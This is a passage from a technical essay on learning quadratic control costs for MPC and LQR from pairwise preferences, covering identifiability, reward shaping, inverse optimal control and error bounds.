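| Learned from 100 pairs | 100% | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| Learned from 400 pairs | 95.25% | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 95.2% | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

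The 20-pair cost is the paper's strongest evidence against relying on pair accuracy, because it predicted the preferences better than random matrices did but produced a controller that satisfied them less well. It ordered 90.6% of the test pairs correctly, over seven percentage points more than the random matrices. The labels favored faster settling, yet its controller took a median of 16 steps to settle, against 10 for the random matrices. In at least one run, the masses hadn't settled when the simulation ended after 30 steps.

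Between 400 and 1,000 pairs, the two measures again moved in opposite directions, but this time accuracy fell and control improved. Test accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 94.2%, a difference of three pairs if the test set again had 500. The median settling time fell from 9 steps to 8, and the longest from 17 to 11. The drop in accuracy is so small that it could be due to which pairs were in the test set. The drop in the longest settling time is harder to dismiss and would probably matter more to an engineer.

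Training accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a quadratic cost suits the preferences. With 100 pairs, the fit reproduced every training answer in this experiment, even though no quadratic cost is right in general. It reproduced only 98% of them in the quadratic experiment, where a quadratic cost is right. The mismatch in this experiment became visible only with 400 pairs or more, when training accuracy settled at about 95%.

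Krupa and colleagues repeated the settling-time experiment without the rule about peak force, leaving out all pairs with equal settling times. For this version they report only how the controllers behaved:

| Cost used by MPC | Median settling time | Longest settling time | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrices | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 10 | 16 | 1.53 |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 7 | 9 | 3.06 |
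| Learned from 400 pairs | 5 | 9 | 5.48 |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 5 | 6 | 6.38 |

The paper concludes that dropping the tie-breaker gives shorter settling times but larger forces, as expected. That holds for 20, 400 and 1,000 pairs. At 100 pairs, the average peak force was slightly lower without the tie-breaker (3.06 against 3.21), so the tie-breaker didn't visibly reduce force there. Even with it, the controllers learned from 100 or more pairs pushed more than four times as hard as those with random matrices. This is consistent with the stated preference, under which force matters only when the settling times are equal. But most of these controllers would hit the force limit of 1 used in the quadratic experiment, and the paper doesn't test how quickly they would settle under that limit.

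The settling times also look less impressive beside the training data, where the median was 6 steps. With the tie-breaker, none of the learned controllers matched that, but without it, those learned from 400 and 1,000 pairs had a median of 5. The comparison is rough because the test runs began from different random states. But El Hasnaouy and colleagues similarly say that, in the earlier work, it took hundreds of comparisons to learn a cost that outperformed the controllers behind the data. This fits the settling-time results better than the quadratic ones, where 20 pairs were enough to beat random matrices on average.

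### How much human time?

Krupa and colleagues conclude that 50 trajectories and a few hundred evaluations of the preference function give good results, and they take this to mean that MPC can be tuned with relatively little machine and human time. The claim about machine time is well supported, since each fit took a few seconds at most. They did not measure human time. At half a minute per comparison, 400 comparisons would take an expert more than three hours, and the results in these tables would apply only if the expert stayed equally consistent throughout. In a follow-up meant to reduce the number of questions, El Hasnaouy and colleagues also used a formula in place of the expert.

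## Can different weight matrices agree on every comparison?

In the quadratic experiment, a cost could order almost every test pair correctly without its matrices resembling the true ones. More data would correct some of these errors in the matrices but not others. Weights are identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would determine them. For several natural kinds of trajectory pair, the weights are not identifiable, because very different weight matrices agree on every pair. A cost with the wrong weights can then score 100% on a test set of any size.

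### Doubling every weight

Multiplying Q and R by the same positive number c multiplies every cost by c, so the order of every pair stays the same. We therefore can't determine c from error-free labels, but we can estimate it from labels with errors, because under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of an answer equal the difference in cost, which scales with c.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding results for rewards in problems with finitely many states and actions. Noise-free comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward, but comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise of known strength do. A person who sometimes errs can therefore reveal more about the reward than one who never does, because the error rate depends on how close the two trajectories are in reward.

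However, the strength of the noise has to be known. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences with a temperature T that divides every difference in reward. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every difference. If the simulated person labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, they label it correctly 75% of the time at T = 2. The answers therefore determine only the ratio c/T. The formula that Krupa and colleagues use sets T to 1, which measures cost in units of the person's inconsistency.

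The noise may also vary from pair to pair, for instance when an engineer studies some plots carefully and glances at others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models this by giving each pair its own unknown multiplier on the difference in reward. With suitable multipliers, any reward that orders every pair the way most answers do can reproduce the answer frequencies exactly. We can therefore learn only the order of each pair from the frequencies, however many we collect.

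A common factor does no harm to control, but the other ambiguities change the ratios between the weights.

### Directions that the pairs never test

Adding a vector δ to the weights w changes a pair's cost difference, w·d, by δ·d. If δ·d = 0 for every pair in a data set, then w and w + δ give every pair the same cost difference, and therefore the same order and Bradley-Terry probability. Labels for these pairs, noisy or not, can't be used to distinguish w from w + δ.

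All such δ form the null space of the matrix whose rows are the moment differences. The number of independent invisible directions is the number of weights minus the number of linearly independent rows. The three-mass system has 24 weights, so Krupa and colleagues' smallest training set, with 20 pairs, left at least four independent directions in which Q and R could move without changing any training prediction.

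More pairs don't help if they all lack the same thing. Suppose that an engineer always starts the three masses in a mirror-image position and pushes the outer two equally, so that p₁ = p₃ throughout. The part of the cost that involves only these two positions is then

Q₁₁p₁² + 2Q₁₃p₁p₃ + Q₃₃p₃² = (Q₁₁ + 2Q₁₃ + Q₃₃) p₁².

Only the sum in brackets matters. The true matrix in the quadratic experiment had 40, 0 and 40 in these places, which gives 80. So do 25, 15 and 25, and the matrix stays positive definite. A reader of the second matrix would conclude that the expert particularly disliked seeing both outer masses on the same side, but a million mirror-image runs could not confirm or refute this. (Krupa and colleagues used random starts, which break the symmetry.)

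### Pairs that start together and end at the target

Some directions stay invisible however varied the runs are, because the physics of the machine ties the moments together. The cart from the second section moves according to p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k). Squaring both sides and adding up the steps gives

2Σpv + Σv² = p(N)² − p(0)².

The right-hand side depends only on where the run starts and ends. If two runs start at the same position and both finish at the target, the left-hand side is the same for both and cancels in the moment difference. For example, the abrupt and gentle runs differ by −1 in Σpv and by 2 in Σv², so their left-hand sides differ by 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0.

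Adding any number s to both Q₁₂ and Q₂₂ therefore changes the cost of each run by −s p(0)² and leaves the difference between the runs the same. With Q equal to the identity and R = 0.25, setting s = 1 lowers the cost of the abrupt run from 14 to 10 and that of the gentle run from 11.5 to 7.5. If Q starts as the identity, it stays positive definite for s between about −0.62 and 1.62, so the weight on squared velocity can be anywhere between about 0.38 and 2.62 while the weight on squared position stays at 1.

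The same argument works for any linear machine. Take a symmetric matrix M and follow the quantity x'Mx from one step to the next. Since x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k),

x(k+1)'M x(k+1) − x(k)'M x(k) = x'(A'MA − M)x + 2x'A'MBu + u'B'MBu,

with x and u on the right taken at step k. When we add up the steps, the intermediate terms on the left cancel, leaving x(N)'M x(N) − x(0)'M x(0). For a run that ends at the origin, this is −x(0)'M x(0). So if we add A'MA − M to Q, B'MB to R, and a cross term A'MB that prices products of states and inputs, the cost of the run changes only by an amount that depends on its start. Both members of a same-start pair share that amount.

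The costs considered here have no cross term, so A'MB must be zero. If the rule x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) comes from sampling a continuous motion at fixed intervals, A is invertible and therefore MB = 0. Then B'MB = 0 as well, so R doesn't change. With n states and m independent inputs, the symmetric matrices M that satisfy MB = 0 have (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 free numbers. The cart has one, s. The three masses have 10, because they have six states and two inputs. Different choices of these 10 numbers give different Q, because the two forces can steer the chain from any state to any other, which ensures that every nonzero M changes Q.

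If the pairs are varied enough, weight matrices that agree on every comparison can differ only by scale and a member of the M family. Suppose the pairs include every sequence of inputs that brings the machine from a given start to the target in a long enough time. The cost is then a convex quadratic function of the inputs. If two such functions rank all the sequences alike, one must be a multiple of the other plus a constant. The curvature of the cost doesn't depend on the start, so the multiple is the same for every start and only the constant can vary. Dropping the first step of a run leaves a run from its second state, so the extra cost of each step must equal the constant for the state before it minus the constant for the state after it, as in the M family.

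### Potential-based reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described this family in another form in 1999, as potential-based reward shaping in reinforcement learning, where a program learns behaviour from rewards. Their method adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where the potential Φ is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. In the sum of discounted rewards along a trajectory, all the potentials cancel except the first and last, and the best behaviour stays the same. The quadratic version has γ = 1 and Φ(x) = −x'Mx, with a minus sign because a reward is a negative cost.

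Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete trajectories can't reveal a potential Φ that has the same value in every initial state, even when the noise is known and the data are unlimited. Φ must be equal across initial states because their comparisons may involve trajectories that start in different states. When both trajectories start in the same state, they share the value of Φ there, so this condition is unnecessary. Restricting the data to same-start pairs therefore leaves more of the reward undetermined.

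*ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same effect in ordinary ranking. The Bradley-Terry model can place items on a common scale only if a chain of comparisons links them, and even then only up to an added constant. Same-start pairs never link trajectories from different starting states, so each starting state's group of trajectories can have its own constant. The quadratic form of the cost restricts these constants, because they must all come from one matrix M.

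### How exact is this in the published experiments?

Krupa and colleagues compared runs from different random starts and stopped them after two seconds, when the masses would not generally have come to rest. Changing Q along the M family therefore changed some of the cost differences in their data, so the exact ambiguity doesn't explain why their learned matrices looked different from the true ones. A more likely explanation is that changing Q in some directions affected the cost differences only slightly. The next section estimates how far the weights can move in such directions.

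The setting of El Hasnaouy and colleagues is closer to the exact case because both runs in a pair start from the same state and the cost includes a final-state matrix. If we subtract M from that matrix, the leftover term x(N)'M x(N) also disappears, and the cost of every run changes by exactly −x(0)'M x(0), regardless of where the run ends or how short it is. A fit that learns the final-state matrix along with Q and R therefore could not determine Q from any number of such pairs.

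When the pairs don't decide between members of the M family, some other part of the fitting procedure has to. In the fit described in the second section, a small penalty on the traces of Q and R breaks the tie. For the cart, the trace of Q changes by s, so the penalty favours the smallest s that keeps the matrix positive definite. If the true Q is the identity, the cheapest matrix with the same cost differences is close to

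Q₁₁ = 1, Q₁₂ = −0.62, Q₂₂ = 0.38.

The off-diagonal entry would come from a penalty with a coefficient of 10⁻⁶, or from the random starting point if the solver stopped before the penalty had taken effect. An engineer might misread it as a sign that the person was fairly tolerant of a cart that moves away from the target.

### The same controller, until the machine changes

LQR only needs to compare controllers that eventually bring the state to the origin. Moving Q along the M family changes the cost of all these controllers by the same amount from any given start, so the same controller stays optimal and K doesn't change. MPC also produces the same plans, even with input limits, if its final-state matrix is adjusted as just described. Without that adjustment, MPC plans that end short of the target can change.

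The M family is therefore harmless if the weights are only used to control this machine. It matters for recovering the weights, and especially for reusing them on another machine, because A'MA − M depends on the dynamics.

For example, suppose an engineer learns a cost for the cart and then upgrades the controller to act twice as often. In each step the cart now covers half the distance, so p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.5v(k). The terms that used to cancel now leave a remainder:

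2Σpv + Σv² = 2(p(N)² − p(0)²) + 0.5Σv².

On the old cart, the identity matrix and its variant with s = 1 were interchangeable. On the new cart, the variant penalises speed as though its weight were 1.5 instead of 1, so the two costs produce different controllers. The engineer could not have determined which matrix to use on the new cart by comparing complete runs from the same start on the old one.

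Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger negative result about transfer. If the reward may depend on the next state, and the data can't be used to determine how the reward is spread over the possible next states, then the learned reward can take any values in the new environment wherever the dynamics differ. A quadratic cost without a next-state term can vary far less, as the cart example shows, but still enough to change the controller.

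### A narrow range of controllers

The one-state machine has as many inputs as states, so MB = 0 implies M = 0. By the previous argument, sufficiently varied pairs would determine r/q exactly. But trajectories usually come from controllers rather than arbitrary inputs, and those controllers may be similar.

Let every run follow the rule u = −Kx for some gain K between 0 and 2, with no time limit. The state shrinks by a factor of 1 − K at each step, so Σx² is a geometric series that adds up to x(0)²/(2K − K²), and Σu² is K² times as large. The cost is

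φ = x(0)² (q + rK²) / (2K − K²).

The slope of this expression with respect to K has the same sign as (r/q)K² + K − 1. As K increases, the cost therefore falls until K reaches the value where r/q = (1 − K)/K², then rises. If all the gains in the data lie between 0.05 and 0.3, the cost falls over the whole range as long as r/q is at most 0.7/0.09, or about 7.8. Under every such cost, the run with the higher gain is preferred in any comparison between runs with the same start.

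The table shows the cost of a run from x(0) = 1 with q = 1:

| Gain | r/q = 0.01 | r/q = 1 | r/q = 7 | r/q = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.26 | 10.28 | 10.44 | 10.77 |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 5.32 | 5.63 | 6.32 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 2.89 | 3.56 | 5.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.96 | 2.14 | 3.20 | 5.49 |
| Best possible gain | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The first three costs rank the four runs identically. If the person's true ratio is 1, a learned ratio of 0.01 or 7 predicts every pair correctly, however many pairs the test set contains. Only the last cost makes a mistake, because its best gain falls inside the range and it ranks a gain of 0.2 above one of 0.3. The best gains of the three indistinguishable costs run from 0.31 to 0.99. A later section calculates how much worse the resulting controllers perform.

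This ambiguity differs from the M family because the moment differences span both weights, so computing the null space would not reveal it. Changing r/q alters the cost differences, but never enough to reverse one. Bradley-Terry noise could therefore help. With r/q = 1, the cost difference between gains of 0.05 and 0.1 is about 7 times the difference between gains of 0.2 and 0.3. With r/q = 7, it is about 13 times as large. Given enough repeated answers, the right ratio could be identified from their log-odds.

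But that assumes the noise has the same strength for every pair, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* drops this assumption. Skalse and colleagues likewise warn that their results about noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. And a researcher who checked only pair accuracy would still see 100% for all three costs.

If every run in the data set is sluggish, the preferences show only that faster would be better. Including better controllers solves this. If the gains extended to 0.9, a person with a true ratio of 1 would prefer 0.62 to gains on either side of it. Each near-tie between a lower and a higher gain would then narrow the range of possible values for r/q, and unlimited pairs would determine it.

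### Would demonstrations do better?

In control theory, learning a cost from demonstrations is called inverse optimal control, or inverse LQR when the cost is quadratic and the system is linear. Control theorists usually assume that the demonstrations are optimal and that the system matrices A and B are known.

Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, consider an expert who follows one fixed gain indefinitely. They prove that, even if R is known to be the identity, two Q matrices give the same gain exactly when they differ by A'MA − M for some M with MB = 0. (They write ΔP for −M and add conditions that keep the matrices positive semidefinite.) Same-start comparisons cannot distinguish Q matrices that differ in this way either. The paper's worked example uses the same cart, with velocity listed before position. It starts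 from a cost that penalises only position and effort, then adds a number between 0 and 1 to both the velocity weight and the off-diagonal entry, and the gain doesn't change.

If R is also unknown, demonstrations of a fixed gain can leave more of the weights undetermined than comparisons do. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies an expert who replans at every step, as MPC does. Without limits on the inputs, this expert also follows a rule of the form u = −Kx. K has mn entries, so it can't determine more than mn unknown weights. For the three masses, mn is 12, and Q and R have 23 weights once we fix the scale, so at least 11 dimensions remain free. Complete same-start comparisons leave 10, because they also rank runs that the expert would never produce.

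Jin and colleagues also show when further observations stop adding information about the cost. All costs that reproduce the observed inputs predict the same inputs throughout the affine hull of the observed states, which is the smallest flat set that contains them (a line for two points, a plane for three). For a machine with six state variables, the affine hull of seven observed states in general position is the whole space. Every cost that fits those observations then predicts the expert's input in every state, so further observations cannot narrow down the cost.

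Demonstrations do identify Q if the expert plans for a fixed finishing time and doesn't replan. In *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) assume that R is the identity and the final state has no cost. The optimal gain then changes from step to step, and they prove that the full sequence of gains determines Q uniquely if the run has at least n + 2 states.

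Their proof works backward from the last input. That input affects only the final state, which the cost function doesn't include, so the optimal last input is zero. The input before it affects only one state that the cost function includes, so its gain depends directly on B'Q. Any other Q that gives the same gain must differ from the true one by a matrix ΔQ with B'ΔQ = 0. The gain one step earlier adds the condition B'A'ΔQ = 0, and so on. If the inputs can steer the machine to any state, these conditions together make ΔQ zero. For the cart, B'Q is the bottom row of Q, where s would appear.

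Zhang and colleagues also give a test that uses trajectories instead of gains. Each demonstration gives (N − 2)m equations for the n(n + 1)/2 entries of Q. For the masses, a run with 10 states gives 16 equations for 21 unknowns, so at least two demonstrations are needed, and the equations must also be independent.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, prove that Q is still identifiable when it need not be positive semidefinite and the demonstrations vary in length. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States*, also treat R and the target as unknown. They give sufficient conditions for Q and R to be unique up to a common factor, including a horizon of at least 2n and demonstrations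 that cover all directions of the state space at every step. For the masses, these conditions require a horizon of at least 12 and at least seven demonstrations.

Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026) also recover the dynamics in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*. They show that the gain can determine A, B, Q and R together if it varies enough during a run, the final-state matrix is a known multiple of Q, and the trace of R is fixed. They define three numbers that measure how varied the states are, how much the gain varies, and how strongly a change in the weights would show in the data. As any of these numbers approaches zero, small measurement errors cause large errors in the result, so weights that are identifiable in theory may still be impossible to recover accurately in practice.

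The finite-horizon results require an expert who eases off when no later cost remains to be avoided, as an optimal controller does, because this is how the final gains reveal Q. Someone trying to bring a machine to rest and keep it there has no reason to ease off, so their behaviour would look more like a fixed gain, which doesn't identify Q.

### What would identify Q and R up to scale?

The finite-horizon proofs work because the runs end away from the target, and the same idea applies to comparisons. If a cost has no separate final-state matrix, M changes the cost difference between two runs that stop early at different states by the gap in x(N)'M x(N), which makes M detectable. Skalse and colleagues prove the strongest result of this kind: with known Bradley-Terry noise, comparisons of all possible fragments of any length, including single steps, determine the reward completely, including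 its scale. However, a person shown half a run may well judge it by how they expect it to continue, and their answers would then follow a different cost.

Pairs with different starts also make M detectable, and they can narrow down r/q in the one-state example. A run from 1.5 with a gain of 0.3 costs 4.81 if r/q = 1 and 7.19 if r/q = 7, while a run from 1 with a gain of 0.1 costs 5.32 and 5.63. The order reverses even though both gains lie in the narrow range. El Hasnaouy and colleagues say that comparisons between different starts aren't meaningful. That is true of their example, a run that never leaves the target, but if the person's preferences across starts follow the same quadratic cost, it isn't true of every pair. Neither of the two MPC papers tests that assumption with people, who might favour the run that starts closer to the target.

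Using a second machine avoids that problem. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, because changes that are invisible in one may be visible in another. For the cart, same-start comparisons at both sampling rates would be enough. The invisible changes add equal amounts to Q₁₂ and Q₂₂ at the original rate, but add twice as much to Q₁₂ as to Q₂₂ at the faster rate, so only a change of zero is invisible at both.

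An engineer can also remove the ambiguity by assuming that Q is diagonal. For the cart, s must then be zero. For the three masses, the assumption imposes 15 conditions on the 10 free numbers in M, which would normally leave only M = 0. However, a diagonal Q can't represent a person who cares about combinations of states.

Researchers can check for invisible directions before asking anyone a question, since the moment differences depend only on the trajectories. With p weights, if the stacked moment differences have fewer than p − 1 independent rows, no set of answers will identify Q and R up to scale. Having at least p − 1 independent rows doesn't guarantee identification, though, as the sluggish one-state controllers show. Noise-free answers single out the true ratios only if every other set of ratios mispredicts at least one available pair. Ratios close to the true ones can mispredict only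 pairs whose two trajectories the person finds almost equally good.

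## How wrong can the weights be at a given accuracy?

With finitely many pairs, many different weight matrices reproduce all the answers, and many more reproduce 95% of them, even when unlimited pairs would determine Q and R up to scale. How much these matrices can differ depends mainly on how much the moment differences vary and in which directions.

### The consistent set never closes

With finitely many pairs, the consistent set (the cone of weights that reproduce every answer) has some width in every direction. For the true weights w, each pair has a cost difference w·d = −g, where g is above zero because the person strictly preferred one of the runs. Changing the weights by δ changes this difference by at most |δ||d|, so the predicted answer stays the same as long as |δ| is below g/|d|. The smallest of these limits over finitely many pairs is above zero, and all weights within that distance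 of w reproduce every answer. The cone can shrink to a single ray only if there are infinitely many pairs that come arbitrarily close to a tie.

For example, suppose again that the true weights of the one-state machine are q = 3 and r = 1, and that the person compares the fast run, which costs 64, with three others:

| Run | States | Σx² | Σu² | True cost | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
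| Slow | 4, 2, 1 | 21 | 6 | 69 | q > 2r |
| Through 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 17 | 10 | 61 | q < 6r |
| Through 1.5 | 4, 1.5, 0 | 18.25 | 8.5 | 63.25 | q < 3.33r |

After three answers, q/r can be anything from 2 to 3.33. The tightest upper limit came from the closest tie, 63.25 against 64.

Labelling more pairs doesn't always add information. Krupa and colleagues drew all their training pairs from 50 trajectories. Error-free answers about those trajectories give one ranking, and the 49 comparisons between neighbours in that ranking imply the answers to all 1,225 possible pairs. So however many pairs they label, at most 49 planes bound the set of consistent costs, in a space with 23 free ratios between weights. If the test pairs came from the same 50 trajectories, every cost consistent with the full ranking would score 100% on the test.

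### From accuracy to an angle

Two weight vectors w and v disagree on a pair when w·d and v·d have opposite signs. These signs depend only on d's projection onto the plane containing w and v. In that plane, w·d changes sign across the line perpendicular to w, and v·d changes sign across the line perpendicular to v. If the angle between w and v is θ, these lines also cross at angle θ, so the signs differ in two opposite wedges, each with angle θ.

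Now suppose the moment differences are Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. All directions in the plane are then equally likely, so the two wedges contain a fraction 2θ/360° = θ/180° of the pairs. At 95% accuracy, the learned weights are therefore 9 degrees from the true ones, and at 99.8% they are 0.36 degrees away.

If the covariance is some other matrix Σ, we can write d = Σ^½ z, where z has equal variance in every direction. Since w·d = (Σ^½ w)·z, the angle that matters is now the one between Σ^½ w and Σ^½ v. The share of pairs on which w and v disagree is therefore

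arccos(ρ)/π, with ρ = w'Σv / √(w'Σw · v'Σv).

Assuming mean zero is harmless because swapping the two trajectories in a pair reverses the sign of d without changing whether w and v agree.

For equal variances and error-free answers, Hsu and Mazumdar (2023) prove a closely related bound in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*. If both weight vectors have length 1, the distance between them is at most π times the share of pairs on which they disagree. High accuracy therefore guarantees nearly correct weights under these conditions.

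But a small weight can have a large relative error even when the angle is small. In the masses experiment, the vector of true weights has a length of about 70, almost all from the three position weights of 40. Tilting this vector by 0.36 degrees moves its tip by 0.44, enough to change one force weight from 0.2 to 0.64. Tilting it by 9 degrees moves the tip by 11, so an off-diagonal entry could be 11 instead of zero.

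These figures assume equal variances, which the experiment probably didn't have. Matrices with every diagonal entry equal to 5, roughly the middle of the range that Krupa and colleagues used for their random matrices, are 47 degrees from the true weights. With equal variances, they would order about 74% of pairs correctly. The random matrices ordered 82.6% correctly, which suggests that the pairs varied less in some of the directions in which those matrices were wrong.

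### When some directions hardly vary

Suppose a cost has two weights, and the two entries of d are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The true weights are (1, 1) and the learned weights are (1, 5). Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives the vectors (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.05), which are 2.3 degrees apart. The two costs therefore disagree on about 1.3% of pairs, even though the second learned weight is five times too large.

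Here is the disagreement for several values of the second weight when the first is correct:

| Learned second weight (true value 1) | Both standard deviations 1 | Standard deviations 1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 21.8% | 2.9% |
| 17 | 23.1% | 5.0% |

Leaving out the second term lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, the second weight could be anywhere from zero to about 17, and at 99.8% it could still be anywhere from 0.37 to 1.63.

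Changing units can turn an example with equal variances into this one. If a term is recorded in units that make its moments a hundred times smaller, its weight must be a hundred times larger to give the same cost. Accuracy doesn't change, but the ordinary angle between the weight vectors does. The angle in the formula uses Σ, so it is the same in any units.

Rescaling would not help if the data hardly vary along some combination of weights. For the cart, adding s to both Q₁₂ and Q₂₂ changes the cost of a run by s(p(N)² − p(0)²), which cancels in same-start pairs that end exactly at the target. If the runs instead end within 0.1 of the target, p(N)² is at most 0.01, so setting s = 1 changes each cost difference by at most 0.01. By comparison, the abrupt and gentle runs differ by 1 in Σp² alone. The value of s now affects the cost differences, but only a pair with nearly equal costs could reveal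 that it is wrong.

Real moment differences are not Gaussian, since they are sums of squares and products, but the formula is still exact for any distribution in which all directions are equally likely after the rescaling by Σ^½. For other distributions, the weights can be further off than the formula implies. For example, the four sluggish one-state controllers from the previous section, with gains from 0.05 to 0.3, form six same-start pairs. With the covariance of these pairs, the formula gives a disagreement rate of 1.9% between costs with r/q = 1 and r/q = 7. The two costs actually agree on all six pairs, because no moment difference falls between their dividing lines.

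### What the estimation theorem bounds

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a theorem for people whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and any reward that is linear in known features. A quadratic cost has this form, with the moments as features. The paper also extends the theorem to comparisons of whole trajectories from the same start.

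Let z be the learned weights minus the true ones, n the number of comparisons, D the number of weights, and Σ the average of dd' over the pairs in the data. If Σ is invertible, maximum likelihood gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

√(z'Σz) ≤ C √( (D + log(1/α)) / (γ²n) ),

where C is a constant and γ depends on the limits placed on the weights and features.

The norm of z on the left measures the typical error in the predicted cost difference for a pair like those in the data, since z'Σz is the average of (z·d)². In the two-weight example, z = (0, 4) has an ordinary length of 4 but a length of only 0.04 in this norm. A data set large enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.04 in this norm could therefore still leave the second weight at 5 instead of 1.

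To get a bound on the weights, we divide the theorem's bound by the smallest standard deviation in any direction, which is 0.01 here. This makes the bound 100 times looser. Because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, offsetting this would take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

If the pairs leave some direction untested, Σ is not invertible, and Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. The theorem then holds, but the pairs still provide no information about that direction. The theorem's limit on the error there is always at least C times the maximum length they assumed for the weight vector.

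The constants are also conservative. γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a point set by the largest weights and features allowed. The slope is 1/4 at a tie but about 1/150 at a cost difference of 5, where the model assigns a 99.3% probability to the lower-cost trajectory being preferred. The bound is therefore loose for people who rarely err, and the theorem doesn't cover the error-free labels that Krupa and colleagues used. The theorem is useful here because its norm identifies the kind of error that a given kind of data can rule out.

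As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues also suggest choosing the pair with the largest d'(Σ + λI)⁻¹d, where λ is a small positive number, instead of drawing pairs at random. This value is large when d points in a direction that earlier pairs have hardly covered. In the two-weight example, this rule would favour a pair that differs almost entirely in the second moment over a typical one, provided the difference is large enough. The rule can only select from pairs the researcher is able to produce, and it may not be possible for two runs to differ much in the second moment.

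### Where the off-diagonal entries may have come from

When the data barely constrain the weights in some direction, the rest of the fitting procedure determines them there. This may explain why Krupa and colleagues learned significant off-diagonal entries when the true cost was diagonal. Three parts of their procedure could have contributed.

The penalty on the traces of Q and R can favour off-diagonal entries, as it did for the cart. In the mirror-image example from the previous section, the data fixed only the sum Q₁₁ + 2Q₁₃ + Q₃₃ = 80. The true entries 40, 0 and 40 contribute 80 to the trace, while 20, 20 and 20 give the same sum but contribute only 40. The penalty would therefore push the fit toward a large off-diagonal entry that the person never cared about. (Penalising the squares of all the matrix entries would also lead to 20, 20 and 20.) In the masses experiment, random starts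 break the symmetry, so the data constrain the three entries more than in this example. But with error-free answers, even a very weak penalty can affect which of the solutions consistent with the data the fit reaches.

The solver is another possible cause. Plain gradient descent would leave a barely constrained weight near its random starting value, because the slope of the loss in that direction is small. Adam, however, divides each step by the recent size of the slope. Krupa and colleagues set its learning rate to 0.01, so an entry of the Cholesky factor can move by about 0.01 per step, or about 2 over 200 steps, however small its slope, as long as the slope keeps its sign. This is a substantial change, since the starting matrices had diagonal entries of at most 10, whose square roots are at most 3.2. Adam can therefore enlarge off-diagonal entries even when the evidence for doing so is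 very weak.

The encoding makes some entries of Q depend on the same entries of the factor L. For instance, Q₁₁ is L₁₁² and Q₁₂ is L₁₁L₂₁. If L₂₁ is 1 and L₁₁ grows from 2 to 6.3, then Q₁₁ rises from 4 to 40 and Q₁₂ rises from 2 to 6.3. The solver can keep Q₁₂ at 2 only by lowering L₂₁, which barely improves the fit if the pairs contain little information about Q₁₂.

Choosing the best of 20 fits by test accuracy would not remove such errors. Fits that differ mainly in poorly covered directions order almost the same test pairs correctly, so their accuracies are nearly equal.

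This explanation is likely but untested. If it is correct, the errors in the learned matrices should lie mostly in the directions in which the moment differences vary least. Anyone with the trajectories and the learned matrices could check this. If the errors lie instead in directions in which the differences vary a lot, a 99.8% accuracy would be hard to explain.

### How many comparisons does a quadratic cost need?

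The number of unknowns gives a first indication of how wrong the weights can be. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies people who prefer whichever of two items is closer to their personal ideal. Everyone shares the same distance measure, a quadratic form with an unknown matrix. The earlier method in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* handled a single person and worked well in experiments, but it lacked the kind of guarantees given in *One for All*.

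With f features, the matrix has f(f + 1)/2 distinct entries, and each person's ideal adds f more unknowns. Canal and colleagues first suppose that people can state exactly how much two items differ in squared distance from their ideal. Even then, a single person must give at least as many answers as there are unknowns. In control, the ideal is known to be the origin, so only the matrices have to be learned. The three masses have 24 weights, and a chain of ten masses with two forces would have 213. The number of questions therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

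Real answers give only the order of the two items in a pair. For this case, Canal and colleagues prove separate results about prediction and recovery. For one person, the bound on the excess prediction loss shrinks roughly as f/√n, so the number of comparisons needed again scales as f². Unlike the prediction bound, the recovery bound depends on how evenly the items cover the space of weights, because the bound on the squared error in the matrix is divided by the square of a singular value that measures the least-covered direction. Canal and colleagues leave for future work how this singular value changes with the number of features and items, so their theorem gives no concrete sample size for recovery. The bound on the error itself falls only as the fourth root of n. Taken literally, this means halving the error would require 16 times as many comparisons, though such upper bounds are often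 loose.

In their simulations with ten features and ten users, one variant recovered the matrix slightly better than the method that predicted held-out answers best, except when there were few comparisons.

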